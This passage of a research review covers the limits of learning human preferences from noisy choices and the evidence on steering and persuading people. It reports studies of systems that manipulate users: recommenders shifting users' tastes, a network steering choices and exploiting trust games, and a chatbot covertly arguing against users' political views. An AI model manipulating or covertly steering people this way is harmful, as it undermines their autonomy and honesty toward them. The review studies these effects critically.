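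The limit on accuracy is close to 100 percent for anyone who knows the criteria, and AI judges that received them were almost always right. Without any information about the person, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9 percent in its best subject area. It may have had an advantage, because it had also written the answers. Reward models designed for personalisation scored between 49 and 68 percent.

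Giving general reward models a person's past questions made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. The questions evidently contained useful information that the reward models couldn't extract by themselves.

Because the researchers constructed these pairs from stated criteria, the results don't show how often people would have chosen the matching answer. The memory study suggests that they might sometimes have preferred the less personal one. But the near-perfect scores suggest an easier way to personalise answers than collecting hundreds of comparisons. In the pension example, an assistant could ask whether the person wants a short answer or a detailed one. If raters' tastes never change, the reply would raise the assistant's best possible accuracy from 60 to 100 percent.

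## Statistical theory: learning preferences from choices that cannot be predicted

A reward model that often mispredicts someone's choices can still learn what that person prefers. Random errors in the person's choices average out over many choices, which reveals the option they favour. But if the errors are consistently biased in one direction, they don't average out, and more data makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

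### Fifteen lunches

Suppose a canteen offers Ana a sandwich or soup each day, and she takes the sandwich on a random 70 percent of days. Nobody who knows only Ana and the menu can expect to predict a given lunch correctly more than 70 percent of the time. But an observer who doesn't know which dish she prefers can watch 15 lunches and guess that it is the one she chose more often. That guess has a 95 percent chance of being right. Even when it is right, an observer who predicts her favourite every day will still be wrong about three lunches in ten.

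If both dishes are equally likely beforehand to be her favourite, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about which one it is. A single lunch provides 1 − h(0.7) = 0.12 bits of information about her favourite, where h is the binary entropy from Fano's inequality. The other 0.88 bits of uncertainty in each lunch are noise, which remains however well the observer knows her.

The number of choices needed rises steeply as a person's choices get closer to a coin toss.

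| How often the person picks their favourite | Information per choice about which it is | Choices needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 3 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 7 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 15 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | about 65 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | about 270 |

The first column is also the upper limit on accuracy in predicting a single choice. Going from 60 to 55 percent lowers that limit by 5 points but quadruples the number of choices needed to learn the preference. That may not matter much, because someone who picks one dish 55 percent of the time probably likes the two about equally, and an assistant that gets the preference wrong does little harm.

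### What randomness reveals

Someone who always takes the sandwich is predictable, but we can't tell from their choices whether they like it slightly more than the soup or far more. Ana sometimes takes the soup, so under the Bradley-Terry model we can infer how strongly she prefers the sandwich. Taking the sandwich 70 percent of the time corresponds to a score difference of 0.85.

Suppose she also takes the sandwich over salad 95 percent of the time, a score difference of 2.94. Soup must then score 2.10 more than salad, so the model predicts that she would take soup over salad 89 percent of the time, even though she has never faced that choice. If she had always taken the sandwich, we could not tell which of the other two she prefers.

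Measuring the strength of a preference takes more data than finding the favourite. After 100 lunches, the estimate of her sandwich rate would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which puts the score difference between roughly 0.4 and 1.3.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about comparisons in general. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of two options, but Bradley-Terry noise also reveals how far apart they are in value. Many other kinds of noise do not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls relying on noise with such a specific structure "an undesirable crutch" for an algorithm.

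Systematic mistakes can also reveal preferences if the observer knows their form. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated decision-makers with various biases and had a program infer which of 64 possible reward functions each one had. When the program knew the bias, every type of irrationality but one could make the inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. For example, short-sightedness can reveal whether a driver likes speed, because a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they do, while a far-sighted driver behaves the same way in either case.

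When the program instead treated a systematic bias as random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether.

### Is disagreement between raters a ceiling?

Ball (2025) argues that preference-based training has a "structural" ceiling that averaging, more data and more computing power can't lift, because raters disagree on 30 to 50 percent of subtle comparisons. The argument is part of Ball's case for *CAPE*, a method for training language models on written requirements that a program or another model can check.

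The averaging argument leads to a different conclusion when raters share a preference and err at random. If two raters disagree 30 percent of the time and every pair is equally difficult, each rater picks the better answer 82 percent of the time, and the majority of five raters does so 95 percent of the time. At 40 percent disagreement, the figures are 72 and 87 percent. At 50 percent, each rater picks the better answer only half the time, and adding more raters doesn't help. Ball's range therefore runs from noise that a few extra raters would mostly remove to labels that reflect no shared preference.

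Reward models can also average out noise across different pairs, without needing several labels for each pair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a large AI reward model in place of human raters so that they knew the "true" score of every answer. They generated up to 300,000 comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise and labelled each pair once. The noise reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, so even a predictor that knew the true scores would have matched only 66.4 percent of them.

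Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the noisy labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the true scores of the selected answers kept rising, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. At that rate, a second improvement of equal size would take more than a billion comparisons. The same formula also fits the results without noise, so noise doesn't explain the slow growth. The experiment is good evidence that random error doesn't impose a ceiling, though it leaves out the systematic errors and lasting disagreements of human raters.

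Ball's own results also fit poorly with a fixed ceiling. To learn from comparisons, those experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model without a separate reward model, and took the majority vote of five raters for each comparison. The trained models broke the requirements 17.8 percent of the time with a tenth of the data and 13.1 percent with all of it. Most of the gain came early, and the last doubling of the data brought only half a percentage point, less than the typical variation between training runs. There may well be a plateau, but Ball didn't vary how much the raters disagreed, so the experiment can't show that disagreement causes it.

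Adding preference training after CAPE training also raised the model's win rate from 56.1 to 63.7 percent, so the preference data evidently contained something useful that the written requirements lacked.

How much raters disagree also depends on what they are asked to do. When Ball asked five raters whether an output was good medical advice, they agreed 63 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 85 percent when the question was whether the output recommended only approved drugs and flagged the risks. Unsurprisingly, it reached 99 percent when the raters ran a program and reported its result.

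Ball's stronger point is that two raters who disagree may both be right by their own values. More labels won't make those raters agree, but they will help measure how preferences are divided. A developer might learn that 60 percent of people prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer detailed ones, but would still have to decide whom to serve or find out which kind of answer the person asking prefers.

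### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose Ana slightly prefers soup but takes the sandwich 70 percent of the time because it is next to the till. If we infer her preference from the dish she chose most often, we now have a 95 percent chance of being wrong after 15 lunches and are almost certain to be wrong after 100. Her lunches are exactly as predictable as before, and a list of them would not reveal the mistake.

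An option that someone chooses most of the time isn't necessarily better for them, even when the errors average zero. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that the conclusion depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose that on 70 percent of days Ana would enjoy the sandwich 1 point more than the soup, and on the other 30 percent she would enjoy the soup 3 points more. She takes the sandwich on most days, but on average the soup is better by 0.2 points. An assistant that had to order her the same lunch every day should order soup. The Bradley-Terry model rules this case out by assuming symmetric noise.

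Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to avoid that assumption. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so if Ana's rare soup choices are very quick, she may like soup a great deal on those days. If she takes the sandwich 70 percent of the time, their test compares the share of her soup choices made within any given time with the share of her sandwich choices made within that time. If the soup share is never more than 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times the sandwich share, she prefers the sandwich on average, whatever the shape of the noise. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models, using response times as a signal of preference strength.

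A judge may also miss an important difference between two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the Bradley-Terry score difference becomes

default tendency + attention × difference in value.

Suppose one of two chatbot answers contains a subtle but serious error, which makes it 2 points worse. With full attention and no default tendency, 88 percent of judges would choose the sound answer. With a tenth of that attention, 55 percent would, and a standard reward model would conclude that the answers are almost equally good. The information per label falls from 0.47 to 0.007 bits, and a reliable majority takes about 270 judges instead of 3. In such cases a developer would do better to give a few judges more time or help than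 to hire hundreds of hurried ones. A near-even split also doesn't always mean that choosing the wrong answer would be harmless.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority chooses correctly in every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60 percent of the time and A over C 60 percent of the time, but they choose B over C 88 percent of the time because C's fault is easy to notice next to B. If people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not change this.

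Xing looked for signs of such distortions in 15,001 visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. Some voting patterns were inconsistent with any single set of scores, by more than chance would explain. Mixing different voters and prompts could have caused this inconsistency, and ignoring it lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for chance, so the Bradley-Terry model fits these votes well overall. But a good fit doesn't rule out a shared bias. If everyone favours familiar formats, for example, the model's scores will include that bias.

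### Perfect prediction without known preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer can predict everything a person will do, and ask whether the observer can then work out what the person wants. The observer has to split the behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For every reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour.

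One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd ones are among the simplest:

- Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- Ana wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- Ana wants the opposite of everything she does, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Each is barely longer than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account would probably be longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and of what kind. The paper gives an argument for this claim but not a proof. It also points out that every sensible account has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which her wants and her way of pursuing them are both reversed.

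Asking Ana what she wants doesn't get around the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. To interpret it, an observer has to assume something like "people usually mean what they say about their wants". Armstrong and Mindermann call claims like this normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The result is correct but less discouraging than it sounds, because modest assumptions rule out implausible explanations, such as that Ana hates sandwiches and has eaten them by mistake for years. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes that people may have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and infers these together with their preferences. In simple simulated settings, its conclusions resembled those of human judges. Chan and colleagues also found that giving the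 program the type of bias helped even without the bias's exact strength.

In the harder cases, reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If Ana buys crisps every afternoon and says every evening that she wishes she hadn't, an assistant could predict both perfectly and still not know whether to order crisps for her.

### Raters who contradict themselves

All these arguments assume that there is a preference to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the judgments developers collect don't reflect one. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Some people have no opinion and answer to be polite, while others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

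Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for repeated judgments and found 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as ratings with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the results don't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference.

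PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, includes pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. There were only three such pairs, so the percentages may not apply to other topics.

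Averaging can still identify the preferred answer when some judges have no opinion and choose at random. If 30 percent of judges toss a coin and the rest choose answer A 70 percent of the time, A wins 64 percent of comparisons. A still wins the majority, but it takes about twice as many judges to be 95 percent sure of that, and the estimated score difference shrinks from 0.85 to 0.58.

Preferences formed on the spot are more troublesome, because the average depends on how the researcher asks. Suppose a judge prefers a cautious answer when the instructions mention safety and a direct one when they mention helpfulness. Asking a thousand times with the first wording would give a precise estimate of the judge's preference under that wording only. A developer could learn how the judge responds to each wording, but would still have to decide which response should count.

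Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters who were more inconsistent than the median were more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. If so, it would matter a lot, because averaging removes only noise that cancels out.

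Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters would look consistent even if they paid no more attention than lenient ones. The finding therefore doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

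### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and had to explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to object in 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

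The 91 percent is a rate of unnoticed swaps, not of wrong labels, because a normal labelling system would have recorded the original click. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the study doesn't measure how stable the choices were. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing the swap. The explanation drew on the substituted answer in only 21 percent of swaps, and most of the remaining explanations were too vague to classify. The rate of unnoticed swaps does suggest that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes in recorded labels.

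Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 16 percent of the labels halved a small model's reward margin, which is the average score difference between the preferred answer and the other one. Halving a larger model's margin took 33 percent. The small model's accuracy on unaltered test data fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent.

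The averaging argument predicts much of this. If 90 percent of people prefer an answer and we flip a fifth of the labels at random, 74 percent of the labels are still for that answer. A model still ranks the same answer first, so its accuracy needn't change, but the difference between the two answers' scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

But the rankings changed too. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the small model ranked a different answer higher than the model trained on the original labels did in about 20 percent of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 8 percent from wrong to right. Many of these were presumably close calls, where the original model did little better than chance. The scores also became more strongly related to answer length.

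Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on the original labels to judge the results. The benefit over a random choice shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50 percent, where the labels contain no information. Every corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

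Which labels are wrong matters more than how many are wrong. Flipping the 30 percent of labels with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the 30 percent with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Flipping the smallest-margin labels is a systematic error because it reverses all the close comparisons instead of a random share of them. Wu argues that people are most likely to overlook swaps on such close pairs, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges.

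### When high accuracy means that a model has learned preferences

Near the limit, a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in how many preferences a model has learned correctly. Suppose people pick their favourite 70 percent of the time on every pair, and a model identifies the favourite correctly in a share f of pairs. Its accuracy is 0.7f + 0.3(1 − f), or 0.3 + 0.4f. A model with 66 percent accuracy is only 4 points below the limit but has the wrong favourite in one pair in ten. If people pick their favourite only 55 percent of the time, a model with the same share of wrong favourites is only 1 point below the limit.

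The reward model in the chatbot-memory study had an accuracy of 72.8 percent, and the retest put the limit between 74 and 85 percent, or a wider range given how few people took it. If all pairs were equally hard to predict, the model would have picked the more likely choice on between 83 and 98 percent of them. This is much better than its error rate of over a quarter suggests, but the range is too wide to tell whether the model had nearly finished learning.

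Accuracy can't show that a model has learned how strong preferences are, because an overconfident model can make the same guesses as one with the right probabilities. A log loss close to the conditional entropy is better evidence, but inferring preference strengths from the probabilities still requires an assumption about the noise.

The test also has to include the kinds of options the model will face in use. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models on comparisons with simulated user errors, then trained agents to maximise the learned rewards. With two kinds of error, the reward models were at least as accurate on test comparisons as one trained without errors, yet the resulting agents performed far worse. The learned rewards resembled the true ones in the situations the comparisons covered, but the agents moved into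 situations where the two differed.

A model that passes these tests has learned how people choose under the test conditions. To conclude that it has also learned what they prefer, a developer needs some reason to think that people's errors in choosing aren't systematic. The most direct check is to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, the wording of the question or the time available, and see whether people still favour the same option. If Ana takes the sandwich 70 percent of the time when it is next to the till but 40 percent of the time when the soup is there, a model that predicts her lunches as well as possible has partly learned how the placement of the food affects her choice.

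## Steering experiments: does a limit on prediction limit manipulation?

A canteen manager can sell more soup by moving it next to the till, without predicting what any customer will have for lunch. Limits on prediction apply to the conditions under which researchers recorded people's choices, and a manipulator changes those conditions. Manipulation depends on steerability, which is how much an influencer's actions change the probabilities of someone's choices.

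### Predicting a choice and changing it

Suppose Ben orders lunch in an app that preselects either the sandwich or the soup, and he keeps the preselected dish 90 percent of the time. Each day the app's manager tosses a coin to decide which dish to preselect. An observer who sees only Ben's past lunches can predict the next one with at most 50 percent accuracy, because the sequence has an entropy rate of 1 bit per lunch. The manager, who knows the default, can predict Ben's lunch 90 percent of the time, and can also influence what he will probably eat by choosing the default.

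The default carries 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bits of information about Ben's lunch, which is one way to measure his steerability. It would carry none if he ignored the default, and a full bit if he always kept it. This measure works only because the coin toss makes the default random. If the manager preselected soup on cold days and Ben liked soup in cold weather, the default would carry information about his lunch even if he ignored it.

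The table compares four customers who face the same random default.

| Customer | Takes the sandwich when it is the default | Takes the sandwich when soup is the default | Observer's best accuracy | Manager's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who usually keeps the default | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Avoids gluten | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Likes sandwiches | 95% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

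The customer who avoids gluten is the easiest to predict, but the default has no effect on what that customer eats. Habits can be hard to shift even when people have no such reason for them. In *Rooted in Choice*, a researcher describes individuals who consistently favour one of two seemingly identical options, and calls the persistence of these biases remarkable.

Knowing the default doesn't improve the accuracy of predictions for the customer who likes sandwiches, but by changing it, the manager can get that customer to choose a sandwich 95 percent of the time instead of 65.

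Controlling a choice does make it predictable to anyone who knows how it is being influenced. If preselecting soup makes Ben take it 90 percent of the time, anyone who knows that soup is the default can predict "soup" and be right 90 percent of the time. So if nobody could predict his lunch correctly more than 70 percent of the time on soup-default days, the manager couldn't make him take soup on more than 70 percent of them. But a limit on prediction restricts manipulation in this way only if it covers a predictor who knows what the influencer did, under the conditions the influencer created, and the published limits usually don't.

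### Small pushes on a large crowd

Supermarkets and election campaigns mostly care about totals. Suppose 10,000 people are each equally likely to choose either of two options, and a campaign raises everyone's chance of choosing the first option by 5 percentage points. That option will gain about 500 choices, give or take 50. Each person's choice is still almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, because the best possible accuracy in predicting it has risen only from 50 to 55 percent.

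If the influencer pushes half of these people, knowing who was pushed doesn't improve the best guess about anyone's choice and provides only about 0.002 bits of information about each choice.

The influencer can still measure the effect by comparing the two groups. With 10,000 people in each, chance would typically produce a difference of about 70 choices, so a difference of 500 would be obvious. Companies routinely run such comparisons to choose between versions of a web page. They can learn what influences a group's choices without being able to predict what any one person will do.

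### Why a predictor might make people more predictable

A system can also become more accurate by changing the people it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews research on predictions that influence their own targets. Some of these predictions come true because people act on them, and others fail for the same reason. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of drivers crowding onto the route an app lists as fastest and slowing it down.

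Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering. A predictor that learns fits existing behaviour better, while one that steers changes the behaviour. The error after a system goes into use is therefore

error on existing behaviour + change in error caused by using the system.

Suppose a customer has no preference between sandwich and soup, and has picked each half the time in an app without defaults. Any prediction rule tested on those records is wrong half the time. The developer then makes the app preselect the option it predicts, and the customer keeps the default 90 percent of the time. The prediction error falls from 50 to 10 percent, although the app has no new information about the customer's tastes.

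Training a model once on a fixed set of old records does not reward it for changing future choices. The incentive to change choices appears when training rewards a system for what people do over the following weeks, or when developers compare several versions in live use and keep the most accurate. In the second case, they could unintentionally select a version that steers people.

How much a firm gains this way depends on its performative power, meaning its ability to steer a population. According to *Performative Power* (2022), a firm with little power can do no better than learn from the data it observes, while a firm with more can push people towards behaviour it prefers. A monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions for each user, and competition reduces that power. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms can also steer people towards whatever is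 more profitable, so the preferred behaviour need not be predictable.

A recommender that optimizes for its users' long-term satisfaction has a similar incentive, because it can also shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses simulations to compare an ordinary recommender with one penalized for causing such shifts. The ordinary recommender scored higher when judged by the preferences simulated users ended up with (7.49 against 5.28), but lower when judged by the preferences they started with (−0.08 against 6.21).

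The researchers also scored both recommenders by the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The ordinary recommender again did far worse, scoring −1.09 against 4.57. These simulated users changed their tastes according to rules the researchers wrote, so the results are evidence that the incentive exists, but they don't show how far real viewers' tastes would move.

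### Steering people between two buttons

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that learned to steer people by practising on a model of them. Participants chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, the system decided whether each square would pay. Its aim was to make people choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't pay people every time they chose the target.

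The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network with at most ten units to predict the choices of 484 earlier participants. They then trained a second network, through many games against this model, to decide when to place the rewards. Finally, they used the second network to place rewards for 157 new people, while the first tracked each person's choices and rewards. These people chose the target 70 percent of the time.

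The system mainly put the target's rewards where people would find them and the other square's rewards where they wouldn't. Once someone had settled on the target, the system used up the other square's rewards while that person wasn't choosing it. Some people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the system placed a reward on the other square just after they left it. In this task, predicting an individual's next choice helped the system influence later ones.

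Steering also depended on the quality of the model. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another system against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each option from its rewards. That system got Q-learning to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but got the model of human players to choose it only 58 percent of the time. The system trained on the human model reached 76 percent against it. So a manipulator with the wrong theory of how people learn would lose most of the effect.

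In a second experiment, the system had no information about the individual, including how they were responding. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The system chose when the rare shapes appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The system placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

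In each of the third experiment's ten rounds, participants decided how much of 20 units to invest. The researchers tripled the investment, and the system decided how much to pay back. A version that maximised its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, which aimed to equalise the two sides' earnings, reduced the gap between them. The same method can therefore serve a fair or an exploitative goal, depending on what its owner rewards.

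The two-square task came from a contest in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit ways of allocating the rewards. The contest tested whether researchers could influence people's choices more effectively with mathematical models of choice than with qualitative psychological principles. The most successful entry, described by Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, was based on a psychological hunch that people like regularity even when it earns them nothing.

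Their algorithm first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as in the 2020 experiment with the neural networks. They earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices most evenly earned 28 cents on average, and the rest earned 24.6 cents.

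The contest also allowed fixed schedules, which placed the rewards in the same order for everyone, regardless of what they did. Judging from the published comparisons, the best of these got people to choose the target about 65 percent of the time. That is about three quarters of the winner's effect (15 of 20 percentage points), achieved without any information about the individual. The schedules also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the remaining 5 points entirely to reacting to the individual.

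All these experiments gave the influencer unusual control. Participants knew nothing about the squares except the rewards that the system let them find, and they had little reason to care about a cent. Shoppers already know about everyday products such as soup, and a shop can't hide most of that knowledge from them. But the influencer had only a hundred choices to work with, and the 2020 networks were tiny compared with current AI models.

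### Defaults and the dispute about nudges

Ben's default has a well-known counterpart in organ donation. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2003 study reporting that making donation the default could increase people's willingness to donate by 16 to 57 percent. Results like this made governments interested in nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents options, meant to influence the choice without forbidding any of them.

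The typical effect may be much smaller. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a set of nudge studies for which other researchers had found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, the correction reduces the estimated shift from about 18 percentage points to roughly 2. Journals have also retracted several influential nudge studies.

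An average of this kind combines defaults with reminders, labels and many other interventions, so it doesn't measure how well a particular default works. A manipulator also wouldn't use the average nudge, because someone who can test twenty versions on real customers will keep the one that works best. Even 2 points would be worth having across enough people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues add that people who want to exploit nudges could benefit if nudges are generally believed to be harmless.

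### Does an AI persuade better if it knows the person?

Current AI models can argue with someone at length and adapt their arguments to that person. In the largest test so far, giving a model more information about someone made it only slightly more persuasive. If influencing people depended mainly on predicting them, the benefit should have been much larger.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers personalised some conversations in one of three ways. They gave the model the person's view of the issue and the reasons for it, trained the model on conversations that included such details along with age, gender, party and similar facts, or used a reward model with all this information to choose its replies.

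Across these methods, personalisation moved people's agreement by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none of them added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, although the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

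The demographic facts may have helped little because they reveal little about what people think. In Park and colleagues' simulations of a thousand Americans, demographics predicted survey answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer. But the participants in the persuasion experiment had also explained their views in their own words, and even those explanations added little.

A profile may also be redundant once a conversation starts. In the same study, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of that gain may have come from answering the person's objections, which is a form of tailoring that requires no prior knowledge of the person.

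Other experiments are more favourable to personalisation. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues that matched AI-written messages to people's psychological profiles. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), such messages were significantly more persuasive than unpersonalised AI appeals. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports an advantage for replies to harmful posts that take the context into account.

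*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Because the study compared GPT-4 with people, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the information. Evidence was also scarce until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalisation.

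Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured donations as well as opinions, and tested what happens when the personalisation is wrong. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short posts from cancer charities and could donate some or all of a 10-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of reader. For example, an older, right-wing, religious man might see a post written for a young, left-wing, non-religious woman.

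Correct personalisation improved results in the second experiment but not in the first, where false personalisation worsened them. A manipulator who guesses wrongly about someone can therefore do worse than one who makes no guess. Comparing well-matched with badly matched messages can also overstate the benefit of personalisation, because part of the difference comes from the harm done by bad matches.

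The results may conflict partly because the tasks differ. Knowing who the reader is could matter more for a short message, which has one chance to interest them, than for a ten-minute conversation. Personalisation might also work more slowly, through trust. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which access to earlier chats made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. But *Sensed but Not Told* reports that changes in a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy in charity conversations without consistently changing donations.

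### Persuading with more facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as with professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a written conversation.

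The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none was reliably above the AI's average.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Claims seemed to help whether or not they were accurate.

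Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts did no better than those who relied on facts. This is indirect evidence that knowing the person isn't important for persuading them. However, the researchers didn't assign these strategies at random or test the AI with and without a personal profile.

Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders. Someone who knew only the 48 percent rate could guess which opponents would switch hardly better than by tossing a coin. The AI changed more opponents' minds than the human persuaders did, and because its success rate was closer to 50 percent, the individual outcomes were harder to predict from the rate alone.

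Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would act on what they heard. After a conversation with the AI or a professional fundraiser, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

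### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a chosen subject. A company that wanted to influence its chatbot's users would have to raise the subject itself or wait for them to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service to find out how much this difference matters, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

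The 3,160 participants, recruited from registered voters in three American states, used the service for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

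Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

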